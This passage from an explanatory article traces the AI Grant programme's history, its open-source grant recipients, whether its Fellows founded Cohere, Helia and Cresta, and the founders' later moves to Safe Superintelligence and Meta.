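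The founders explained the change by saying that AI research had become abundant, while product innovation was "just getting started". That was a fair reading of 2022, when large companies had published a great deal about language models but few people outside the field had used one. Independent researchers may still have needed help, though, and the founders seem to have recognised this. By mid-2023 they were again offering no-strings grants for open-source work, this time of $10,000 to $100,000, alongside the investments. They also offered time on their Andromeda Cluster, about 2,500 high-end Nvidia GPUs they had assembled for start-ups.

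AI Grant now advertises grants of $5,000 to $50,000, in cash or computing, and names three recipients by their online handles, without giving the dates or amounts of their grants. abetlen worked on llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, a popular tool for running language models on ordinary computers. philpax worked on GGUF, the file format for storing and sharing models for that tool. TySam worked on "10-second models", small networks that train in about ten seconds, so a researcher can try many ideas in an afternoon. All three projects are close to the open-source AI work by individuals that Friedman asked for in April 2017, and other developers can build on them directly.

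### Cohere, Helia and Cresta

When the founders relaunched the programme, they wrote that its early recipients "went on to do important research" and to start companies such as Cohere, Helia and Cresta. They didn't say which Fellow had founded which company.

Two of the three match. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, in 2019, and Kaplan co-founded Helia, a computer-vision company. There is no evidence that the grant led to either company. Gomez had helped invent the transformer, the design Cohere's models use, before he applied to AI Grant with a project on ciphers. Kaplan's award was for an agent that played Atari games. Either man may have gained confidence or useful contacts from being a Fellow, but both were already at leading universities and had done strong work. Friedman and Gross can fairly claim to have spotted them early. "Went on to" means no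 more than that, although readers of a page inviting start-ups to apply might well assume that the programme led to the companies.

None of Cresta's founders is among the 40 names on the list. The company makes software that prompts call-centre workers with phrases that have worked for their best colleagues. Greylock, one of its investors, says that Zayd Enam formed it in 2017 with Tim Shi and Sebastian Thrun, all three AI researchers at Stanford. Fortune (2020) also names Thrun as a co-founder and Enam as chief executive. One of them may have been an unlisted Fellow, perhaps from the third round. But if the award came in 2018, the Fellow can't have started Cresta afterwards, because the company already existed.

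### Where the founders and the programme are now

Friedman announced in November 2021 that he was leaving GitHub, and he and Gross invested together in AI companies through a firm called NFDG. In 2024 Gross also co-founded Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. Friedman and Gross both joined Meta in the summer of 2025. Friedman leads product work at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Gross would run a new group planning how much computing power Meta will need years from now, where to build it, and how to secure chips and energy. Meta's *Media Gallery* lists him as co-lead of Meta Compute.

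Friedman and Gross were both still at Meta when they spoke to Stripe. Collison said it was day 120 of a "singularity" that had begun on 1 January, which dates the conversation to 30 April 2026. Gross said they "used to run a venture firm", and Friedman said Meta left him very little spare time.

AI Grant may be dormant. By November 2026, the directory Superscout was reporting that the link to the open-source grant application no longer worked and that applications for the start-up programme's fourth batch had closed. But the directory may be out of date, the programme may be between batches, and the grants page still offers money for open-source projects.
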